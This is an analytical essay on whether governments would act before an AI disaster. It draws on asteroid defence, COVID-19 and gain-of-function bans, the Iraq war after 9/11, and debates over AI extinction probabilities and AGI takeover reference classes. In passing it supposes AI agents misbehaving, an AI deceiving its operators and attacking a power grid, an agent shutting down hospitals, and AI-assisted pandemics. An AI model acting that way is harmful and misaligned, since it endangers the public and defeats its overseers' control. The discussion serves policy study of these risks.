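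Two weeks after Geneva, Reagan also described the summit to pupils in Maryland, and some of his answers show how little the two leaders' agreement to fight aliens together had settled. In the White House's *Remarks of the President in Discussion with Fallston High School Students* (1985), he recalls telling Gorbachev that the United States would share any missile defence its research produced, but Gorbachev had seemed ready to believe that the research would produce a weapon for attacking the Soviet Union from space. Reagan added that neither side could trust the other while inspections were limited. Governments that wanted to limit AI would have the same trouble separating defence from attack, since a system that defends computer networks can also be used to attack them.

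Stuart Russell used the alien comparison to make almost the opposite point, criticising how calm people were about AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a superior alien civilisation telling humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Like Krueger, he expects people to panic about the aliens, but he writes that the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had caused very little stir. He illustrates this with an email exchange in which humanity answers the aliens' warning with an automatic out-of-office reply.

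Omaar, in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse*, thought the calm was sensible. Many astronomers think intelligent aliens may exist, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that advanced ones might come to conquer. Yet no country has stopped exploring space, and no world leader has proposed spending as much effort on defence against aliens as on pandemics. Omaar concluded that policymakers should not slow AI down because of an equally speculative fear. The comparison is a weak guide to the risk because, unlike aliens, AI is something people are spending billions of dollars to build. But it is accurate about governments, which do almost nothing about threats they consider far-fetched, however deadly.

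Google's chief executive has expressed a similar hope for unity, saying that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" but that humanity is more likely to rally as it rises. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise him for this in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, another page of their supplement. If he is right, the danger partly corrects itself. But a company that counts on others to respond has less reason to be careful, and less care would make that response more necessary.

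In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Drezner argues that people who discuss AI turn to fiction because they judge a new problem by whatever examples come easily to mind, and history offers few examples of technology threatening to end the world. Research suggests that people don't process fiction and fact in fundamentally different ways. A film in which governments unite against an invasion can therefore feel like evidence of how governments behave, even though a screenwriter invented their response.

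No alien invasion has ever happened, so there is no record from which to estimate how often leaders act early. The comparison is useful only for identifying what would make rivals cooperate.

### How AI differs from an invasion

An alien invasion would unite people because the enemy comes from outside, everyone can see it coming, and nobody on Earth profits from its arrival, but AI fits this description poorly.

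Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems. Their employees vote, pension funds own their shares, and armies and hospitals use their products. To stop these companies, a government would have to restrain its own and trust its main rival to do the same. Krueger expects leaders to treat AI like a possible war with a rival power, but they may see AI mainly as something to use against the rivals they already have.

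Even a real outside enemy may not unite its victims. When Hernán Cortés marched into Mexico in 1519 with steel weapons and horses, the people of Tlaxcala first fought him and then joined him against their old enemies, the Aztecs. Thousands of Tlaxcalans helped him take the Aztec capital in 1521. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to fear their Aztec neighbors and could not know what Spanish rule would bring. A government that fears China or the United States more than it fears AI could make a similar choice.

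The arrival of AI is also harder to see. Any observatory could track an alien fleet, and Russell's imaginary message gives a rough arrival date. AI arrives as a series of products, each somewhat better than the last, and experts disagree about when one of them will be able to defeat humanity. There may be no single moment when a president learns that the threat has arrived. This makes a scramble of the kind Dai described more likely, because each new system looks much like one that did no harm.

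Muehlhauser quoted Anna Salamon, a researcher at his institute, who thought that AI resembles an invasion when it comes to profit. She pointed out that Germany would have gained if it had built the atomic bomb first and won the war, whereas nobody gains "if AI runs away and kills everyone". She is right about the disaster, but people can make a great deal of money from AI before it happens.

The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser also quoted, argued that the danger may even attract investors. He compared AI to a racehorse with a good payoff but a poor chance of winning, in a race where the world ends if the horse loses. Suppose that a successful $100 bet earns $2,000 and the horse has one chance in a hundred. In an ordinary race, the gambler loses $79 on average, because his average gain is $20 and his average loss is $99. But if the world ends when the horse loses, his $100 will then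 be worthless whether he bet it or not. He can ignore the loss, so the bet is worth $20 to him.

This reasoning works only for someone whose bet does not affect the race, such as an investor who can tell himself that the company will find the money elsewhere. Heads of government who have the power to stop the company cannot reason this way, so Krueger's appeal to self-preservation should work better on them than on investors.

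But Miller saw a similar problem between states. If the United States and China agreed to develop AI slowly, each would be tempted to break the agreement, because the winner could gain control of everything. Their decisions would depend largely on how dangerous their leaders thought rushing was. A leader might well take the gamble if they put the chance of extinction at 2%, but probably not at 60%.

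People who follow AI closely still disagree about that chance, and about whether it deserves attention at all. On 3 September, lawmakers wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that recent misbehaviour by AI agents "should serve as a warning shot to us all". Eleven days later, Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argued that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. A further obstacle is that policymakers and AI companies each have a reason to leave the matter to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares report that policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have AI under control, while people in the companies say that regulation will fix the problem.

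### Asteroid defence

Asteroids are the closest real case to an alien invasion. They come from outside Earth, a large one could kill nearly everyone, including heads of government, and nobody profits from an impact. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, so any defence against them is based more on argument than on experience of a disaster.

The argument became respectable in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only after it had gone by. Congress then asked NASA to study the problem. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed a network of six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not pay for it.

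In July 1994 pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. The impacts left Earth-sized dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That month a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to catalogue all large objects that cross Earth's path. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide. It reached the goal by 2011, a few years late.

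This case could support the commenter who told Krueger that a warning must be visceral. Congress had ordered a study because of telescope observations and calculations, and it asked for a search because of pictures of explosions. The case could also support Krueger, because the explosions were on another planet and hurt no one. It fits Kingdon's account of policy windows as well, since the astronomers had a plan ready when the comet struck.

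The response was cheap, however. NASA spent about $4 million on the search in 2009 and about $20 million in 2012. In February 2013 an asteroid roughly 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, and by 2014 the budget had reached $40 million. The United States still missed its next target. Congress had told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020, but gave it little money, and by the deadline astronomers had found about 40%. If a government falls this far behind when the cost is small and no industry objects, it is hard to be confident that it would give up a technology worth trillions of dollars because of an argument that the technology is dangerous.

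Besides searching for asteroids, NASA has tested a method of deflecting them before governments needed one. On 26 September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one and threatened nobody. The impact shortened its orbit of nearly 12 hours by about 32 minutes, when engineers would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. The mission cost roughly $325 million.

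Cooperation was fairly easy because a spacecraft of this kind is a poor weapon. Even so, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. This problem is much larger with AI, because the systems a government might want for defence are often the ones it fears.

Governments soon had a chance to use these preparations. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid then thought to be 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. By late January its estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%, so an international network of astronomers issued a formal warning, as existing rules required. A planning group that includes the American, Chinese and Russian space agencies began to discuss the options, and astronomers obtained emergency time on the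 James Webb Space Telescope. The estimated chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, and within a week new observations had brought it close to zero.

This was an early and united response to a small chance of disaster, and it didn't take any deaths to prompt it. It required little beyond telescope time, and no government had to decide whether to pay for a deflection. It also depended on a number that rival states could check for themselves, because an asteroid follows the same orbit whoever observes it. Nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI disaster in this way, so a president who hears 3% from one adviser and 60% from another cannot settle the disagreement by measurement.

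## The view, drawn from pandemics, that even a disaster may not be enough

COVID-19 left governments in no doubt that a pandemic could happen. Estimates of the extra deaths it caused range from 15 million to 35 million. Some people who study AI risk think its aftermath shows that even a disaster on this scale may not lead governments to prevent the next one.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares base this argument on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. Biosecurity experts worried about such research before 2020, because pathogens escaped from laboratories fairly regularly despite the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether the pandemic that followed started in a laboratory, but they argue that even a remote chance that research had killed millions of people should have been enough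 for a ban. They also think a ban would have sacrificed little, since few scientists do this work and it has brought almost no benefit. Yet in August 2025 they found it continuing around the world "largely unfettered". They suspected that the pandemic had made a ban harder to achieve by making the issue partisan.

People who hold this view are right that the origin of COVID-19 is unsettled. In June 2025 an expert group that advises the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that most of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information it requested. Their claim about the research needs more qualification.

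### What happened to the research

The United States had restricted some of this research before the pandemic. In 2014 workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff at another found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill, but that October the government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing such projects one by one. The rules were therefore looser when COVID-19 appeared than three years earlier, and they changed little during the pandemic.

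On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the government suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the suspension into a lasting ban on federal funding. The ban applies to any biological agent and covers experiments that could do serious harm, for example by making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. In the National Institutes of Health (NIH)'s *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

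The ban has large gaps. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote to its policy that stopping all such research by American organisations would take a new law. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and the policy cannot bind laboratories funded by other countries. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

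It is also unclear how well the ban will work where it does apply. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. According to Huxiu, one of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In August NIH (2026) also proposed a new laboratory safety policy, still in draft, to replace the guidelines that followed the 1975 Asilomar meeting.

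Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, and they were right that other countries had done little to join the United States. But the American ban shows that a disaster can have a delayed effect. The order came five years after the pandemic began, from an administration whose officials favoured the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory. Two and a half weeks earlier, the White House had replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page promoting that theory. Partisanship, which Yudkowsky and Soares thought might prevent a ban, seems to have helped produce this one. It also makes the ban fragile, because a later president could reverse it without Congress.

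The policy also bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which have caused no disaster because nobody has made one. They would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned that such a microbe might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the ban followed within 20 months. Here the government acted on an argument alone, as Krueger hopes it will on AI, but the ban was easy to adopt because hardly anyone was doing the research and no industry depended on it.

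### The importance of a known cause

The 1977 influenza pandemic suggests that governments' response to a disaster can depend more on whether its cause is known than on how many people die. The strain was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so it probably came from a frozen sample released through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The pandemic may have killed 700,000 people, but no government admitted responsibility, and no major limits on influenza research followed.

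In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox. The disease no longer existed in nature, and she worked above a laboratory that studied the virus, so almost nobody doubted that the laboratory was the source. WHO was already asking laboratories to give up their stocks, and her death added urgency. By 1984 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, still kept the virus. Eradication had made it easier for the others to give up their stocks.

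A comment by Gwern Branwen under Elmore's essay helps explain the difference. Branwen argues that people infer, rather than observe, that an event was a warning shot. People who already thought the virus had escaped from a laboratory saw COVID-19 as a warning about research. Others saw it as a warning about wildlife markets, or about governments with too much power.

### Fast relief and slow prevention

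Governments did respond to COVID-19 itself. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and sealed off the city on 23 January 2020. By early April governments had told about half of the world's people to stay at home. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, volunteers received the first trial doses of a vaccine in March, and Britain approved a vaccine on 2 December. No earlier vaccine had taken less than about four years to develop. By one estimate, vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year of use.

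The early response to COVID-19 supports a more hopeful view. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments may be willing to discuss pauses and mandatory oversight of AI only after an incident, because they find it easier to respond to a failure than to a forecast. In January 2020, few European politicians would have discussed closing every school and restaurant, but by the end of March most of them had done it.

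But nearly all of this was emergency response, which reduces the harm from a disaster already under way. Prevention has to continue after the public loses interest. The US Congress funds prevention and emergency response differently.

| When | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Main grants to help states prepare for health emergencies | Over $900 million |
| 2020, set before the pandemic | The same grants | $675 million |
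| 6 March 2020 | First emergency law, for public health | $8.3 billion |
| 27 March 2020 | Economic relief | $2 trillion |
| 2020 and 2021 | All federal pandemic laws together | About $4.6 trillion |
| 2023 | The same grants to states | $735 million |

Prices rose by about 18% between 2020 and 2023, so the grants bought less after the pandemic than before it. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics. That was roughly 1.4% of what Congress had spent on the emergency, but Congress never funded it.

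Congress passed a pandemic preparedness law in December 2022, which created a White House office to coordinate the work. By the middle of 2025 the office had almost no staff. That August the health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines using mRNA, the technology behind the first COVID-19 vaccine that Britain approved.

International reform followed a similar course, though governments did finish one part of it. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) credits their 2024 changes to the International Health Regulations with strengthening detection of new outbreaks and improving access to money and medicines. In May 2025 governments adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It does not bind anyone yet, because governments cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex (WHO, 2026).

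The annex is meant to ensure that countries quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive a fair share of the vaccines and tests that companies develop from those samples. During COVID-19, poorer countries had little reason to share samples because richer ones bought most of the early vaccine doses. Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. In September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). By November they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and the United States has left WHO.

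If governments handle AI as they have handled pandemics, they might shut down a dangerous system within days and compensate its victims within weeks, but still be negotiating how to prevent the next disaster six years later. That response would be reasonable if society could recover from the first disaster, but of little use if it couldn't.

### COVID-19 as a focusing event

In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) asked whether COVID-19 was a focusing event, as defined by Thomas Birkland, one of the co-authors. They counted how often new diseases came up in *New York Times* stories and in the Congressional Record, which prints what members say on the floor of Congress, over the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They then estimated how these counts changed with the number of cases worldwide of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, bird flu and swine flu.

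In the paper's model, a rise of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with roughly twice as many entries in the Congressional Record. The paper reports increases of about 70% in entries and more than 300% in news stories, but both figures are too low because it reads the model's logarithmic coefficients (0.706 for Congress) directly as percentages.

Congressional attention depended on more than the number of people affected. By the paper's reading, entries in the Congressional Record rose by roughly a third when bird flu cases rose by only about eight. Experts feared a far worse pandemic at the time, so Congress may have been responding more to that forecast than to the cases.

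COVID-19 only partly met Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare and harmful, but it spread worldwide instead of striking one place, and American officials knew about it before most of the public did. DeLeo and colleagues also argue that it was not sudden, since the United States had weeks of notice.

Congress passed eleven laws in response to the pandemic between March and August 2020. They paid for testing, treatment, unemployment benefits and loans to businesses, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. The main example of learning was a change to the business loans after owners complained about the rules. The paper suggests that a crisis lasting months or years opens several policy windows, but that legislators use them to relieve ongoing suffering. The pandemic also disrupted Congress. Members worked from home from March to June, put off nearly all other business, and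 had fewer of the informal meetings at which they usually exchange ideas.

The study ended while the pandemic was still spreading, so it could not cover what Congress did afterwards. DeLeo and colleagues thought Congress would probably reform public health once the crisis had passed. The 2022 law made modest reforms of that kind.

COVID-19 may also have reduced the attention people pay to other disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in 2026, compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Searches fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The paper attributes this to an excess of information, much of it false, and to political polarisation. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues similarly that people who get their news from separate sources may no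 longer recognise the same AI event as a warning.

The hurricane result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Six storms are a small sample, and the storms differ in strength and in how many people live in their path. People may also have looked for news on social media instead of Google. Even if the decline is real, the comparison cannot show how much of it the pandemic caused, because other things changed in the same years.

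### An AI-assisted pandemic

A 2026 framework counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. One of its examples is a hypothetical pandemic that someone used an AI system to help start. Such a pandemic would clearly meet only some of the framework's eight criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Would an AI-assisted pandemic meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Yes, since AI already widens the group of people who could attempt it |
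| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Doubtful |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Probably |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Probably |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI played a real part | Doubtful |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely |
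| Response ready | A workable policy has well-placed advocates | Depends on work done beforehand |

What DeLeo and colleagues found about COVID-19 makes suddenness less certain than the framework assumes. Timing is a more serious problem. A severe pandemic could occupy governments for years without slowing AI development much, because data centres need few people on site. In May 2020, while Congress was dealing with little except COVID-19, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the language model from which it later developed ChatGPT.

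Attributing a pandemic to AI would be even harder. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 or the influenza of 1918 began, and investigators would also have to show that an AI system had helped the attacker. The pathogen might carry no sign of this help. The best evidence would probably be the AI company's records of what its users asked, but the company may not have kept them or want to reveal them. If the system ran on the attacker's own computer, no company would have any records.

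Police could establish whether AI helped with an attack by catching the attacker. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police announced within a week that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The case met the criterion of attribution, but it produced hardly any backlash against AI. The attacker shot himself just before the explosion, which injured several bystanders but killed nobody, and the information ChatGPT gave him was available elsewhere. The case is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to millions of deaths.

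Backlash is the least likely of the eight. Companies already promote AI as a way to discover medicines, so they could easily use the pandemic to argue for more AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A government could therefore respond sensibly to the disease and still do nothing about the AI systems that helped cause it.

People can do the most in advance about the last criterion, whether a policy is ready. The framework does not apply this criterion to particular events, because a policy's readiness does not depend on which event occurs. COVID-19 suggests that readiness is not enough. Experts had proposals for safer laboratories long before 2020, but people did not agree on a cause of the pandemic that would have made those proposals the obvious response.

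No one has tested the framework systematically. Its criteria come from reasoning about examples, and a case could succeed without meeting all of them. The smallpox death in Birmingham, for instance, turned few people against science in general.

### How a shock can serve another purpose

A shock can also lead to forceful action that has little to do with its cause. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. An aide's notes from that afternoon record Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, giving the instructions "Sweep it all up. Things related and not." He also asked whether the evidence would justify striking the Iraqi ruler Saddam Hussein as well as Osama bin Laden.

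Rumsfeld had wanted to remove Saddam for years. In 1998 he and others who later joined the administration signed a public letter urging President Clinton to do so, and Congress made a change of government in Iraq official American policy. But George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 for a "humble" foreign policy, and before the attacks the supporters of an invasion were only one of several groups around him.

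The first war, in Afghanistan, targeted the organisation behind the attacks. The invasion of Iraq followed in March 2003. Investigators never found that Iraq had helped to plan the attacks, but in an August 2003 poll 69% of Americans thought it likely that Saddam had been personally involved. The attacks also made Iraq's supposed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons seem much more frightening, because Iraq might give them to terrorists. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The public had not demanded the war until officials began to argue for it.

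COVID-19 is a smaller example. In March 2020 the Trump administration used an old public health law to expel migrants at the Mexican border without the usual hearings. Before the pandemic, Stephen Miller, an adviser to the president, had already looked for a way to use that power. The expulsions continued until May 2023, long after most other emergency measures had ended.

Yudkowsky and Soares find some hope in the Iraq war, although they do not defend it. If officials could use one attack to justify an invasion they already wanted, others might use a minor AI disaster, even one caused by a much less capable system, to justify banning superintelligence. They add that this would work only if people in governments around the world already wanted a ban and were ready to act.

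A disaster could also help people who want to build AI faster. Suppose that an AI agent shut down hospitals in several American cities and investigators found that a Chinese company had trained it. Some officials would propose a treaty to limit all advanced AI. Others would want to stop Americans from using Chinese systems and to speed up development at home. The second group would have an easier case to make, because the disaster would seem to support it and American companies would gain from it. Better evidence about the cause might not help the first group. Before the Iraq war, investigators were satisfied that Iraq had no role in the September 11 attacks, and officials still found another reason to invade.

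The two disasters also differ in the kind of danger people saw. COVID-19 killed over a million Americans, several hundred times as many as the attacks, but led to less lasting change in how the country protects itself. One likely reason is that the attacks had human planners who might strike again, while a virus has no intentions. After the attacks, leaders became preoccupied with the possibility of much worse ones, especially with a nuclear weapon or smallpox, but COVID-19 did not create a similar fear of a deadlier virus. An AI disaster could provoke either reaction. People might treat an AI system as an enemy if it deliberately deceived its operators and attacked a power grid, but see the same blackout as an accident if a faulty system caused it.

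A response on the scale of the Iraq war would also be risky. Hillary Clinton's vote to authorise the war hurt her in 2008, when she lost the Democratic nomination to Barack Obama, who had opposed it from the start. If a government banned advanced AI because of a claim that later proved false, voters might be less willing to believe the next warning, even if it were true.

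## The view that no past case is close enough to predict from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think nobody can use past cases to estimate how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they call extinction from AI "an event like no other" and conclude that it has no reference class.

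Narayanan and Kapoor concede that how closely past cases match a new one is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison, which is close enough to set a price. Political events are harder to match with similar cases, and extinction from AI is even less like anything on record. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

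A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of similar past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can count small impacts, extrapolate to large ones and calculate the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasts rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median forecaster put it at 0.38%.

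A government also cannot easily tell from past forecasts which forecasters to trust. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better under a common scoring rule. If they forecast the same events, luck would affect them more equally and roughly 100,000 forecasts might be enough, still far more than a forecasting contest includes.

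They object to using such numbers in policy because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% chance of catastrophe could seem to justify stopping AI development, so a guess could determine policy. Officials also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

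A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and they have no better basis for that estimate. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. That may be a good rule for a democracy, but governments do not behave that way. The United States banned federal funding for mirror organisms because of an argument about microbes that nobody has created.

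Their case against probabilities also concerns the disaster, not the response to it. Nothing like extinction from AI has happened, but governments have often had to decide what to do about a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, as they did with ozone loss and asteroids. Those decisions can serve as a reference class for the response to AI.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast from past cases. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they assume AI is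 similar enough to earlier technologies to follow the same patterns.

If they are right, governments will regulate AI much as they regulated steamboats, meatpacking, mines and aircraft. Companies in those industries competed by neglecting safety, because customers and workers could not judge it and other people suffered the harm. Regulation ended this by making the companies pay for the harm. This resembles the view that governments act after people are hurt, except that the harm would come from many ordinary accidents in separate industries instead of one AI disaster like Chernobyl.

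Self-driving cars fit this forecast well. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis the following year, while Waymo, which had a stronger reputation for safety, became the market leader. Social media fits the forecast badly, since regulators have been slow to act on the algorithms that choose what people see. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to how easily people can trace the harm. Investigators can usually establish whether a car caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about how these algorithms affect users.

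For accidents, they prefer nuclear power to nuclear weapons as a comparison. A reactor accident mostly harms the country that runs the reactor, so governments had little reason to compete by neglecting safety, and public opposition held the industry back in many countries. But their analysis leaves out military AI, where governments have the strongest reasons to race.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. They want governments to require companies to report AI failures, protect whistleblowers, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and help hospitals and power grid operators use AI to find security flaws in their systems. Most of these measures would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring a licence to build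 it. They think the necessary knowledge has already spread too widely, and that relying on a few companies would make the world fragile. They acknowledge that defence against a superintelligence would require "humanity to unite against a common enemy". They fear the concentration of power this unity would bring, although people who compare AI to an alien invasion hope for it to happen.

By May 2026 they were also predicting how governments that ignored this advice would act. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions" that are more onerous and less effective. An action is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm appears, burdens companies for what others do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking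 process. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, and blaming them is satisfying, whereas resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies.

Their historical examples suggest that governments overreach and then retreat. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post online any description of how to make a bomb. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, until court rulings and later administrations undid most of the rules.

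This forecast is close to the one people draw from pandemics, that governments will neglect prevention and then take drastic emergency measures. Narayanan's assessments of governments' preparations vary. He sums up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track" in his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, hosted by the World Bank, but the May essay calls the government's record on resilience "underwhelming".

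A "normal" technology can still be disruptive. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, whom the May essay answers, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that it is normal for new technologies to bring financial bubbles or monopolies that require government intervention. Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because even its developers do not know what dangers will emerge. He thinks this can justify stopping companies from selling some products.

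The forecast also depends on the speed of AI progress. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the trend, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that improves them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this will begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to measure progress toward it at a new research organisation, announced in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). If recursive self-improvement made AI much more capable within months, governments that regulated one industry at a time would probably be too slow.

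### How far the choice of class moves a number

Zach Freitas-Groff tried in 2023 to do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider hopeless. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for disasters caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly everything people can. He looked at what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species appeared, how dangerous earlier inventions turned out to be, and even how often companies recall cars and meat. These are some of his estimates for a fifty-year period:

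| Class and measure | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species: share of other species they wipe out | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| New intelligent species: share of resources they take | 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Other alleged threats: chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Threatening inventions: chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
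| Products: share with a serious defect | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

The estimates for resources range from less than one ten-billionth to a half. The range is wide partly because Freitas-Groff was unsure which species to include in the class. Humans use about half of the world's land, but other apes are also intelligent and have taken over very little. He therefore also divided the human figures by the number of great ape species (8) or primate species (450), or by the number of genera in each group (4 and 72).

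The lowest figure, 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹, seems to contain a mistake. People and their livestock make up about 0.016% of all living matter by weight. Dividing this share by 8, 450, 4 and 72, then halving it as he did for his fifty-year estimates, gives exactly that figure. But the four divisions are alternatives, so there is no reason to apply them all. Dividing by 450 alone and halving gives about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The highest estimate would still be nearly three million times the lowest.

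An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the few largest estimates, while a geometric mean gives tiny ones much more influence because it depends on orders of magnitude. The arithmetic mean of the two extremes, 50% and 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹, is about 25%. Their geometric mean, which Freitas-Groff calculates from odds, is about 0.0009%. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the estimates is right and nobody knows which, but the geometric mean makes more sense if all of them are rough measurements of the same quantity. Over the whole class, the two means differ by a factor of more than 400, so the choice of mean matters almost as much as the evidence.

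A forecast also depends on how the forecaster counts past cases. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a standard formula for events that have never happened, 1 / (2 + 2*n*), where *n* is the number of inventions that could have seemed threatening. Grouping these inventions into about ten categories gives a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years of a new one, while counting about 90 inventions separately gives roughly 0.5%.

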